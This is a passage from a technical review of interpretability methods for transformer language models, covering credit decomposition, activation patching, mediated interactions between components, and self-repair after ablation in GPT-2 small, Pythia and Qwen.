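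That difference fits the IOI circuit, in which the second occurrence of a name supports that name through copying but suppresses it through the name movers' queries. CP-LRP cannot trace the suppression through the queries, so more of the positive credit remains. Still, Chen and colleagues point out that such a comparison has no ground truth.

Even with a single method, credits can sum exactly to the wrong quantity. GPT-2's raw logits are often around −100 because of an offset that the softmax cancels. When Chen and colleagues applied AttnLRP to the raw logit, the credits added up to a number that included this arbitrary offset. They then tested the scores by zeroing input embeddings one after another, starting from either the most or the least relevant token, and recording the probability of the model's original prediction. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall faster when the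 most relevant tokens are zeroed first. This happened for only 6% of examples with the raw logit, but for 99% of sentences when they applied AttnLRP to the logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

### Do frozen contributions track interventions?

Frozen contributions needn't match causal effects, but they may still be a useful guide to them. The best evidence on this comes from the same study. Chen and colleagues' procedure, UNPACK, treats both attention patterns and neuron activations as selections, and holds them at their recorded values while tracing credit back from the output.

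UNPACK also gives a pair of components an interaction score, which measures how strongly the earlier one contributes to the later one's selections. If the later component is an attention head, the score is the spread of the earlier component's contributions to the attention scores across token positions. Only the spread matters because adding the same amount to every attention score leaves the softmax output unchanged. If the later component is an MLP, the score is the length of the vector that the earlier component contributes to the neurons' inputs.

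Chen and colleagues compared these scores with ablations in five Pythia models, which are open models of different sizes trained on the same kind of text. Using 1,000 sentences, they summed each component's scores over all later attention heads and, separately, over all later MLPs. They then subtracted the component's output from the input to all later attention layers, or to all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted held-out text. They ranked components within each layer, so that each was compared only with others that had the same receivers. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings.

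| Model | Components ablated | Correlation, attention | Correlation, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pythia 410M | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

So the scores are a good guide to which components matter most to later layers, across a fortyfold range of model size. Chen and colleagues say the figures are lower for attention because a disturbance there acts less directly, by changing attention patterns.

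The test covers only part of the method, though. It concerns rankings, averaged over many sentences and receivers, so it doesn't check the size of any one effect. The scores also come from single connections, before UNPACK passes credit backwards, so the correlations don't validate its longer paths. A component that writes a large vector into the stream will also tend to have a high score, and removing it will tend to do damage. Testing how well the length of that vector alone predicts the damage would show how much the scores add.

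UNPACK's credit for individual input tokens passed the zeroing test on all 300 sentences in GPT-2 small. But another method, Information Flow Routes, passed on 99% with a nearly equal average gap between the two orders, even though its scores are never negative and don't depend on which output token is being explained. The test evidently rewards finding tokens that matter to the model in general, and provides little evidence about whether a token's credit for a particular answer is right.

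Known circuits provide some support for the longer paths. Excluding layer 0, UNPACK ranks the S-inhibition heads first among the sources of the name movers' queries. Among the sources of the same name movers' *keys*, the S-inhibition heads have a median rank of only tenth and appear in fewer than half of the tracings. This agrees with the IOI circuit. Two other results also match the circuit. Duplicate token and induction heads rank highest among the sources for the S-inhibition heads' values, and previous token heads have a median rank of third among the sources for the induction heads' keys.

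The agreement is weaker on another GPT-2 small task. The prompts have the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model should continue with a number above 32. Chen and colleagues checked four claims, taken from an earlier circuit study, that a component relies on a group of others. With layer 0 excluded, the highest-ranked member of each group had a median rank in the top four, but the other members could rank much lower. Of six heads that are supposed to feed the MLP in layer 8, the best ranked 2nd and the worst 31st out of 60 candidates.

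Contribution and causal effect differ most clearly in layer 0, whose components keep their high credit on ABC prompts. Among the sources of the S-inhibition heads, induction head 5.5's share of the credit falls from 3.0% on IOI prompts to 0.25% on ABC prompts, while head 0.1's rises from 10.8% to 14.7%. Chen and colleagues therefore propose that a drop in credit on such prompts is the sign of a component that matters for the task.

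This signature is not entirely reliable. Heads 0.1 and 0.10 are duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit, but they look like a bias under this signature. This may be because each head writes an equally large vector on both prompts, and so receives similar credit, while the difference between the two vectors carries the signal about repetition. Path patching measures the effect of that difference. The signature also requires a matched set of prompts without the task, which Chen and colleagues did not have for the task involving years.

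The UNPACK paper says its method of assigning credit scores "measures contribution under the computation the model actually performed, not causal effect under intervention", and complements intervention without replacing it.

### Skill paths

Even if an exact decomposition doesn't settle which pathways are causal, it can provide a list of candidates to choose among by intervention. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Skill Path* to look for paths in GPT-2 small that carry general skills, such as copying a pattern from earlier in the text.

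Their obstacle is the MLP, which reads the sum of the attention output and the stream $X$ and responds to it nonlinearly. They therefore add a compensation term, defined as whatever is left over when the MLP processes the two parts separately:

$$\text{mlp}(\text{attn}(X)+X)=\text{mlp}(\text{attn}(X))+\text{mlp}(X)+\text{compensation}.$$

Repeating this for the individual heads splits each layer into 29 parts: the unchanged stream, 12 heads, the MLP acting on the stream, the MLP acting on each of the 12 heads' outputs, two compensation terms and a bias term. By construction, these parts add up exactly to the layer's output. The decomposition is "linear" only in that it is a sum, since most of the parts are nonlinear functions of $X$.

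In the earlier example of $(a+b)^2$, setting $a=1$ and $b=2$ gives separate parts $a^2=1$ and $b^2=4$ and a compensation term $2ab=4$, the portion of the output that requires both. The error terms in a replacement model likewise make a sum exact by adding what the named parts leave out. Chen, Yang and colleagues exclude the compensation and bias terms from the graph in which they search for paths, so the candidate paths omit part of the complete sum. They also say that removing a path leaves all components outside it unaffected, which is true only if one keeps the compensation terms at their old values. In the network itself, those terms depend on all the heads together and would change.

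Chen, Yang and colleagues then select paths in two stages. First, they use an existing automated method that prunes the graph by patching, keeping the connections that matter to the output. They do this for each original text and for two altered versions of it. One version is meant to retain the effects of other skills involved in the text, and the other to show what the model would predict from the last token alone. For example, GPT-2 might continue "Generate a question with a" with "question" because the word occurred earlier or because it often follows "a". Then they count a path towards the skill on a given sample if it survives pruning on the original text but on neither altered version. The path's "skill effect" is the share of samples where it counts, so it is a frequency and not the size of a change in the output.

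They tested the selected paths by removing them from the pruned graph and counting how often the output still matched the original. They did this for three skills: using the previous token, induction, and in-context learning (following a pattern set by worked examples in the prompt), which they tested on four datasets. Removing 50 random paths left between 46% and 62% of outputs unchanged, and removing 500 random paths left 18% to 30% unchanged. Removing a skill's paths, which numbered between 325 and 622, left at most 8% unchanged.

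So the selected paths matter more than random ones, although removing random paths is already very damaging. But the test doesn't show that each set is specific to one skill, because removing any of the sets broke the outputs for all the skills. For instance, removing the 325 previous-token paths left no more than 2% of outputs intact on three of the four in-context learning datasets. Chen, Yang and colleagues argue that complex skills build on simpler ones, and 74% of the connections in their induction paths also occur in the previous-token paths. That could explain the result, but so could a common set of paths that the model needs for almost any prediction. A sharper test would remove the induction paths and check whether GPT-2 can still do the task with years, because only 13% of the connections in that task's paths also occur in the induction paths.

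## What do nonlinear interactions do to the effect credited to a pathway?

When one part of a network multiplies another part's output or switches it on or off, some of their joint effect can't be credited to either part alone. Intervening on one part still gives a single number for its effect, but how much of the joint effect that number includes depends on the state of the rest of the network. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for activation patching, mainly in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit.

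### One replacement in two backgrounds

Suppose a component has output $m$ on the original prompt and $m'$ on the altered one. Let $b$ and $b'$ be the corresponding states of the background. For an attention head, the background is the residual stream entering its layer plus the outputs of the other heads in that layer. The rest of the network computes the final output from the background and the component's output, so the final output is a function $\Phi(b,m)$.

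Suppose the output is the product $y=M\cdot B$, with $M=2$ and $B=3$ on the original prompt and $M=B=1$ on the altered one. Pairing each background with each component value gives four runs.

| Run | Background | Component | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $b$ | $m$ | $3\cdot2=6$ |
| Noising | $b$ | $m'$ | $3\cdot1=3$ |
| Denoising | $b'$ | $m$ | $1\cdot2=2$ |
| Altered | $b'$ | $m'$ | $1\cdot1=1$ |

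Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the effect measured by denoising the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the effect measured by noising the natural indirect effect (NIE):

$$\text{PIE}=\Phi(b',m)-\Phi(b',m'),\qquad \text{NIE}=\Phi(b,m)-\Phi(b,m').$$

Both compare $m$ with $m'$, but in different backgrounds. Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction,

$$\text{INT}=\text{NIE}-\text{PIE}=\Phi(b,m)-\Phi(b,m')-\Phi(b',m)+\Phi(b',m'),$$

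and so $\text{NIE}=\text{PIE}+\text{INT}$ for any function $\Phi$. The effect of changing only the background is the pure direct effect, $\text{PDE}=\Phi(b,m')-\Phi(b',m')$. Adding up the definitions shows that the total effect is $\text{PIE}+\text{PDE}+\text{INT}$. In the example, PIE is 1, NIE is 3, INT is 2 and PDE is 2, and the total effect is $1+2+2=5$.

The names can be confusing because Pearl calls the denoising quantity, PIE here, the "natural indirect effect". *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by distinguishing a "pure" from a "total" natural indirect effect. The drug cures Pearl's patient only in combination with aspirin, so PIE and PDE are both 0 and INT is 1, meaning that the interaction accounts for the whole cure.

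In the example, a decomposition that freezes $B$ at its original value gives $y=3M$. It correctly predicts the noising effect, in which changing $M$ from 2 to 1 lowers the output by 3. The same weight also predicts a denoising effect of 3, but the true effect is 1, and the error equals INT. More generally, a weight computed on the original run includes the original background's influence on the component, even though the decomposition credits the result to the component alone.

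If we credit every part by the same method, the credits don't add up to the total effect, which is 5 here. Noising gives 3 for $M$ and $6-2=4$ for $B$, which sum to 7 because noising counts the interaction once for each factor. Denoising gives 1 and 2, which sum to 3 because denoising leaves the interaction out.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe PIE as the effect that flows exclusively through the component, and NIE as that effect plus a contamination from the background. This description depends too much on which prompt one calls the baseline. If the two prompts swap roles, the old noising effect becomes the new PIE with its sign reversed, and INT stays the same. So it seems better to regard PIE and NIE as the effects of one replacement in two backgrounds, neither of which is neutral.

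*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a four-way decomposition by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, which calls INT the "mediated interaction" and also splits the pure direct effect (PDE). The two parts of PDE are a controlled direct effect, measured with the component held at a chosen reference value, and a "reference interaction". In the example, a reference value of 0 gives a controlled direct effect of 0 and a reference interaction of 2. A reference value of 1 swaps these numbers. Choosing between zero ablation and mean ablation also means choosing a reference value, so it affects how much of a result counts as interaction.

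### When is the interaction small?

The size of INT depends on how far the two inputs differ and on how curved the rest of the network is. Let $\Psi(z)$ be the output as a function of the residual stream $z$ just after the component has written to it, and let $z'$ be that stream on the altered prompt. Write $\delta_M=m-m'$ for the change in the component and $\delta_B=b-b'$ for the change in the background. The function

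$$g(s,t)=\Psi(z'+s\,\delta_M+t\,\delta_B)$$

then moves between the four runs as $s$ and $t$ go from 0 to 1. NIE is the change in $g$ as $s$ goes from 0 to 1 with $t=1$, and PIE is the same change with $t=0$. INT is the difference between these changes, which one can write as an integral of the mixed second derivative:

$$\text{INT}=\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,ds\,dt=\delta_M^{T}\,\bar H\,\delta_B .$$

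Here $\bar H$ is the Hessian of $\Psi$ (its matrix of second derivatives), averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. In the example, we can treat $M$ and $B$ as two coordinates of the stream. The mixed second derivative of $MB$ is 1 everywhere and the changes are 1 and 2, so INT is $1\cdot1\cdot2=2$.

It follows that $|\text{INT}|$ is at most $\|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|$ times the largest curvature on the parallelogram. The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the later computation is affine (linear plus a constant) on the parallelogram. It also becomes small relative to the separate effects when the two prompts are close. Halving both changes cuts the bound to a quarter, while the separate effects of small changes fall only by about half.

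Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked how the interaction depends on distance by gradually moving the outputs of six IOI heads from one value to the other. The interaction grew roughly linearly for each head, but its sign differed between heads. They also use this result to explain why Vig and colleagues (2020) found nearly additive effects in a study of gender bias in language models, where the prompts differed only by a swapped profession.

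Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how much interaction matters in practice by patching every attention head in both directions, averaging the effects over many prompt pairs, and comparing the two rankings of heads. For IOI they used GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, and for other tasks they chose models to match the original circuit studies. The table gives three of the rank correlations.

| Task | How the altered prompt differs | Correlation of NIE and PIE |
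|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.989 |
| IOI | The names trade places | 0.919 |
| IOI | ABC prompts with three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The results for a task therefore depend heavily on the choice of altered prompt, as the two IOI rows show for the same model and behaviour.

Rank correlations can exaggerate the disagreement, however, because many heads have almost no effect and their order is close to arbitrary. On the ABC prompts, a head with a PIE of +0.020 ranks 19th and one with a PIE of −0.021 ranks 133rd, so more than a hundred ranks span about 0.04 logits. But the heads with large effects also change rank, as the per-head results below show.

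Using very similar prompts reduces the interaction but also hides parts of the mechanism. For instance, swapping the names leaves the repetition in place. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that such prompts would have missed the heads that detect the repeated name, while the ABC prompts reveal them.

The curvature result also matters for benchmarks. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues (2023), turns human-written programs into transformer weights. Researchers use compiled models to test circuit-finding methods because the correct mechanism is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the interaction is very small in these models, so noising and denoising should give largely the same results about which components matter. A good score on compiled models therefore doesn't show that a method can handle the interactions in a trained language model.

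### Noising and denoising miss different IOI heads

The ABC prompts allow a closer look because Wang and colleagues had already assigned a role to each of the circuit's 26 heads. The next table shows eight of these heads. Effects are in units of logit difference, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs, and ranked from 1 (most positive) to 144 (most negative).

| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
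|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
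| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Noising understates the effect of the name movers. Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect, yet replacing its output in the original run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Replacing the output of head 9.6 even raises the logit difference. In the original run, other heads also write the correct name, and some compensate when a name mover's output is replaced. On the altered prompt, no other head writes that name, so a restored name mover has its full effect.

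PIE misses the earlier half of the mechanism, so excluding the interaction does not make it the better measure. Head 8.6 is the most important head in the network under noising but has practically no effect under denoising. Most heads that detect the repetition show a similar drop. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that an ABC prompt has no repeated name, so a single restored head in the detection chain has no repetition to work with.

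The design of the prompts may be another reason. Each ABC prompt replaces all the names, but the score still compares the two names from the original sentence. If "Mary" isn't in the altered prompt, the name movers can't copy it, so restoring a head that only steers their attention doesn't help. A name mover's own restored output already contains "Mary". Like direct logit attribution, PIE therefore gives more credit to heads that write the answer directly.

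The 26 top-ranked heads under noising include 19 members of Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the top 26 under denoising include 14. The noising selection contains all nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads, while the denoising selection contains only one of them. However, denoising selects seven of the eight backup name movers, compared with four for noising. Both selections omit the two negative name movers because their effects are large and negative. Ranking by absolute size would include these two, but denoising would still miss heads like 3.0 and 4.11, whose denoising effects are close to zero.

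For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs is larger than the magnitude of its average. With 1,000 pairs, the averages are precise, but they may not describe what a head does on any particular prompt.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore propose reporting the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that mediated interaction, often treated as a statistical nuisance, can carry useful clinical information. In the IOI circuit, a large positive PIE with a negative INT suggests that other heads perform the same function. A PIE near zero with a positive INT suggests a head that matters only when other parts of the mechanism are active. A negative PIE with a positive INT suggests a head that harms performance and that the rest of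 the model partly counteracts.

These patterns suggest hypotheses, but earlier experiments identified the heads' roles. INT is positive for both S-inhibition head 8.6 and negative name mover 10.7, although 8.6 helps the answer and 10.7 opposes it. Heads in another model may not fall into such distinct groups.

### Changing several components at once

Researchers often measure components one by one and then ablate a whole set of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a theorem about the gap between the two results. Let $Y(\mathcal C)$ be the output when one replaces every component in the set $\mathcal C$ with its altered value, and let $Y(\varnothing)$ be the original output. Then

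$$Y(\varnothing)-Y(\mathcal C)=\sum_{M\in\mathcal C}\text{NIE}(M)+\sum_{\substack{\mathcal T\subseteq\mathcal C\\|\mathcal T|\ge2}}\text{xINT}(\mathcal T).$$

The second sum contains a cross-interaction for every pair, every triple and every larger group. For a pair,

$$\text{xINT}(A,B)=Y(\{A\})+Y(\{B\})-Y(\{A,B\})-Y(\varnothing).$$

For larger groups, each term is the part of the joint effect left after accounting for all the smaller groups. In the product example, the separate effects are 3 and 4, and the cross-interaction is $3+2-1-6=-2$, which brings the sum back to the true total of 5. The cross-interaction here has the opposite sign to INT. Each component matters less once the other is removed if the cross-interaction is negative, and more if it is positive.

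A set of $n$ components has $2^n-n-1$ cross-interactions, one for each group of two or more components. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, that is about 67 million. Measuring their sum requires only the joint ablation and the 26 separate ones, but working out which groups are responsible for it is impractical.

The overcounting in the product example also seems to occur in the IOI circuit. The separate noising effects of the 26 heads add up to about 5.7, although the model's entire logit difference averaged only 3.56 on Wang and colleagues' sentences. The two figures come from different sets of prompts, so the comparison is rough. But one would expect an excess when heads form a chain, because removing any head interrupts the same signal and every head receives credit for it.

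The pairwise results support this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the cross-interactions between the four S-inhibition heads and the nine heads that detect the repetition. All 36 were negative, and the largest in magnitude was −0.503, between heads 8.6 and 5.5. This fits the established route, in which the S-inhibition heads pass on information from the induction heads.

All eight cross-interactions between the S-inhibition heads and the two negative name movers were positive. For example, the cross-interaction between heads 8.6 and 10.7 is 0.630. Ablating 10.7 alone raises the logit difference by about 1.25, but ablating it after 8.6 raises the logit difference by only about 0.62. This is plausibly because 8.6 also steers 10.7 towards the correct name, which 10.7 then suppresses, so 10.7 suppresses that name less once 8.6 is ablated.

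Measuring components separately can also understate their importance. An earlier study of the circuit GPT-2 small uses to continue a year with a later one describes the first MLP layers mainly as a chain. A pure chain should produce negative cross-interactions, and the first layer, MLP 0, does interact negatively with each of the next three. But the interaction between MLPs 1 and 2 is positive. Ablating MLP 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the two layers' functions overlap, so each matters more when the other is missing.

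On the IOI task, ablating all 144 attention heads does *less* damage than ablating only the circuit's 26. So once the circuit is ablated, ablating the other 118 heads raises the logit difference. This doesn't show that those heads oppose the correct name in an ordinary run, because their effect can differ when the circuit is working and has to be measured separately. Such interactions also help to explain why circuit faithfulness scores vary from prompt to prompt.

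A head's own INT also does not reliably predict what happens in a joint ablation. Five of the eight backup name movers have a PIE and INT that suggest redundancy. Head 10.10 has the most negative INT of the eight, but its cross-interaction with the three name movers as a group is −0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero. Head 11.2 has an INT of only 0.002 but the largest cross-interaction with the group, 0.596. To find out which heads respond to the loss of the name movers, one therefore still has to ablate the name movers.

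### Telling AND, OR and additive combinations apart

Heimersheim and Nanda used AND and OR combinations to show why noising and denoising find different components. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use this difference to classify connections. They find one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then label connections that appear only in the noising circuit as AND, only in the denoising circuit as OR, and in both as additive.

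They illustrate the idea with a one-layer toy model in which two heads, A and B, feed a unit built from the ReLU function. Each head outputs 1 when active and 0 when ablated, except that B outputs 1.5 when active in the additive version. The three versions behave as follows, where $x$ is the sum of the two outputs.

| Combination | Unit's output | Both active | Only A | Only B | Neither | Noising A | Denoising A | INT |
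|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Additive | $\text{ReLU}(x)$ | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sign of INT thus separates the three cases. The toy model also shows that a piecewise linear network can have strong interactions. For the AND and OR units, the four runs don't all lie on the same linear piece. The interaction is zero only in the additive version, where all four runs do lie on the same piece.

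To test the classification, Chen, Zhu and colleagues applied three existing circuit-finding methods to GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They removed either one or two connections of the same type into the same component and measured the change in the model's output probabilities. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two additive connections did clearly more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR connection did little. The single removals largely repeat the measurements used to assign the labels, so the double removals are more independent evidence.

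The labels also match the known roles of the IOI heads. AND connections usually come from components with different functions, all of which the receiving component seems to depend on, while OR connections almost always come from components with the same function. On three tasks, removing a circuit found by combining both directions impaired GPT-2 small more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone, evidently because noising alone had missed some of the alternative routes.

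Interactions vary in size, though, and a classification by presence or absence loses this information. In the product example, both interventions have an effect (3 for noising and 1 for denoising), so the connection could count as additive even though the interaction makes up two fifths of the total effect. The classification also depends on the cut-off. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some additive connections will appear only in the larger circuit and be misclassified as AND. Chen, Zhu and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both circuits about the same number of connections. Still, the proportions of the three types depended strongly on which circuit-finding method they used, so the proportions reflect the method as well as GPT-2.

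The paper also acknowledges that its scheme cannot identify an XOR combination, which is active when exactly one of its two inputs is. Noising A when both inputs are active raises the output from 0 to 1, and so does denoising A when neither is active. Both interventions change the output, so a method that uses only the size of the change would classify the connection as additive. The signed effects distinguish XOR from an additive connection, because A's activity lowers the output in the first case (NIE = −1) and raises it in the second (PIE = +1), which gives INT = −2.

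### Interactions between distant layers

Most of these measurements come from GPT-2 small. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, looked for interactions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. He searched for a separate circuit of up to six heads and MLPs for each of five pairs of IOI prompts with different names. He then set the outputs of the first head and the first MLP in each circuit to zero, separately and together.

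Only three of the five circuits contained an MLP, so there are three measurements. The table gives each interaction as a fraction of the sum of the absolute values of the two separate effects.

| Names in the prompts | Relative interaction |
|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.124 |
| Alice and Bob | 0.327 |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.066 |

Adding the separate effects would therefore estimate the joint effect fairly well for Sarah and Tom but poorly for Alice and Bob. Three measurements, each on one pair of components, are weak evidence of how large interactions usually are in this model, but they show that the interaction can be substantial even when the two components are in different layers.

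Khemais writes the interaction between two layers as a double integral of a mixed second derivative, similar to the curvature result above. He looked for a simple rule to predict its sign from the two separate effects. One candidate, the sign of their sum, worked in only two of the three cases. He also gives a structural reason to doubt that such a rule exists. The interaction depends on how the first ablation changes the second component's input and on how that component reacts to the change, and neither separate effect contains this information.

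One also cannot yet rule out a large interaction from the weights alone. Khemais derived an upper limit on how strongly an attention head responds to a change at one earlier token. The limit held at all 12 places he checked in Qwen, but the version that uses only the trained weights was typically more than 100,000 times larger than the measured response. Combining such limits over several layers would probably make them even looser.

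Khemais's experiments on five small transformers provide more data and test linear contributions more directly. The models each have four layers and learned an artificial task of looking up values. They have no final normalization, so each component's direct contribution to the logit difference is exactly linear. He removed selected parts of the outputs of heads and MLPs in 18 combinations that involved at least two layers, using 80 prompt pairs for each. He then compared the result with the prediction from subtracting the removed contributions.

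The prediction's error has two parts. The first is the sum of the errors in predicting the effect of ablating each layer alone, and the second appears only when the layers are ablated together. The median sizes were 0.31 logits for the first part and 0.59 for the second, but only 0.30 for the total error, because the two parts often had opposite signs. In one combination of two heads, the first part had a median of 3.85 logits and the total error a median of only 0.11, so the linear contributions predicted the effect of ablating both heads almost correctly, even though their predictions for ablating the heads one at a time were badly wrong.

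## Why can removing an important pathway change so little?

Removing a component can have little effect even when it contributes much of a network's output. On the IOI prompts used in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2 small's average logit difference is 2.57. The direct contributions of the three name movers in the model's IOI circuit add up to 2.52, but setting all three outputs to zero lowers the difference by only 0.28.

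A simple example is $y=\max(a,b)$ with $a=b=1$. Setting either input to zero leaves $y=1$, but setting both to zero lowers $y$ to 0. The separate effects sum to zero, even though the two inputs together account for the whole output. An input's contribution can also be much larger than the effect of removing it. If $a=1.01$ and $b=1$, a decomposition that holds the selection of $a$ fixed attributes the entire output of 1.01 to $a$, but setting $a$ to zero lowers $y$ by only 0.01.

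### How researchers found self-repair

Wang and colleagues noticed the effect in 2022, when they ablated the name movers and the backup name movers took over. They suspected dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so might reward redundancy.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a language model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. The model was a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family, and they tested it on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For every layer, they compared its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer with the drop in that logit after they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the contribution. One would expect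 it to be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output also disrupts later layers that use it.

To find out why, they recorded the direct contributions of all later layers before and after each ablation. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed much more after an earlier one was ablated. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster whose severed heads grow back. Many late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. For attention layer 23 of 32, the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

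Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then looked at single heads on ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit when one ablates a head, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. For the three name movers together, the same calculation gives $-0.28-(-2.52)=2.24$, or about nine tenths of their contribution.

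Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of models from several families, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the compensation exceeded the removed head's contribution, so the prediction improved. The regularity that McGrath and colleagues saw in layer 23 therefore doesn't extend to single heads on arbitrary text.

### What makes up for the loss?

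Some of the compensation requires no response from any later head or MLP. The final normalization divides the residual stream by a scale $S$. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, plausibly because the head's output points in a similar direction to the rest, and the new scale $S'$ is then smaller. The logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

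Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Losing the head's contribution lowers the logit by $1.02\times0.5=0.51$, but the smaller divisor raises it by $0.02\times10=0.2$, so the net drop is only 0.31.

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in Pythia 160M, using the 2% of tokens with the highest direct effect. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they set it to zero. Across many layers and models, they estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this estimate as rough because they had to cap extreme ratios. They also give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

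Later components can also stop cancelling what an earlier one wrote. Suppose a component adds $x$ to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the first component also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found small sets of MLP neurons that produce it. For one head in Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt.

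Attention heads can do the same. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which raises the probability of "war". On IOI prompts, it suppresses the name that the name movers promote, so ablating the name movers reduces this suppression. The two negative name movers account for 39% of the compensation by later attention heads. The backup name movers, by contrast, mostly start contributing only after the ablation.

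The measurements by Gong and colleagues show how these responses combine. The table gives direct contributions to the logit difference.

| Source | Original run | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 attention heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Whole model, including MLPs | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

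The backups thus provide only about half of the compensation. The other heads include the two negative name movers, so much of their change probably comes from those two no longer suppressing the correct name.

Nobody knows why trained networks behave this way. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components can each reduce whatever error remains in the prediction, so a later head reduces it if an earlier one has not. As evidence, they report that the backup heads copy names on ordinary text, and also on IOI prompts when given the residual stream that the name movers read. But previous token and induction heads don't seem to have backups, which counts against this explanation. Some self-repair may also be a by-product of ablation, which can put a model into states that no input produces. The normalization effect seems to be one such by-product.

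### Finding dormant backups

Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set $\mathcal S$. If $z_M$ is the vector of logits after ablating the components in $M$, the two effects of a candidate $u$ are

$$d_u=z_\varnothing-z_{\{u\}},\qquad d'_u=z_{\mathcal S}-z_{\mathcal S\cup\{u\}},$$

and its conditional co-ablation score is

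$$\text{score}(u)=\mathcal E(d'_u)-\mathcal E(d_u).$$

Here $\mathcal E$ measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. In the $\max$ example, with $a$ as the primary set and a plain square in place of $\mathcal E$, $b$ scores $1-0=1$. An input that never affects the output scores 0. The difference $d'_u-d_u$ equals the sum of all interactions between $u$ and members of $\mathcal S$, so there is no need to measure each group separately.

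Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is gone. Let a backup $b$ and an irrelevant component $n$ both have activation 1, and let the logits be

$$z=z_{\text{base}}+\big[q+(1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

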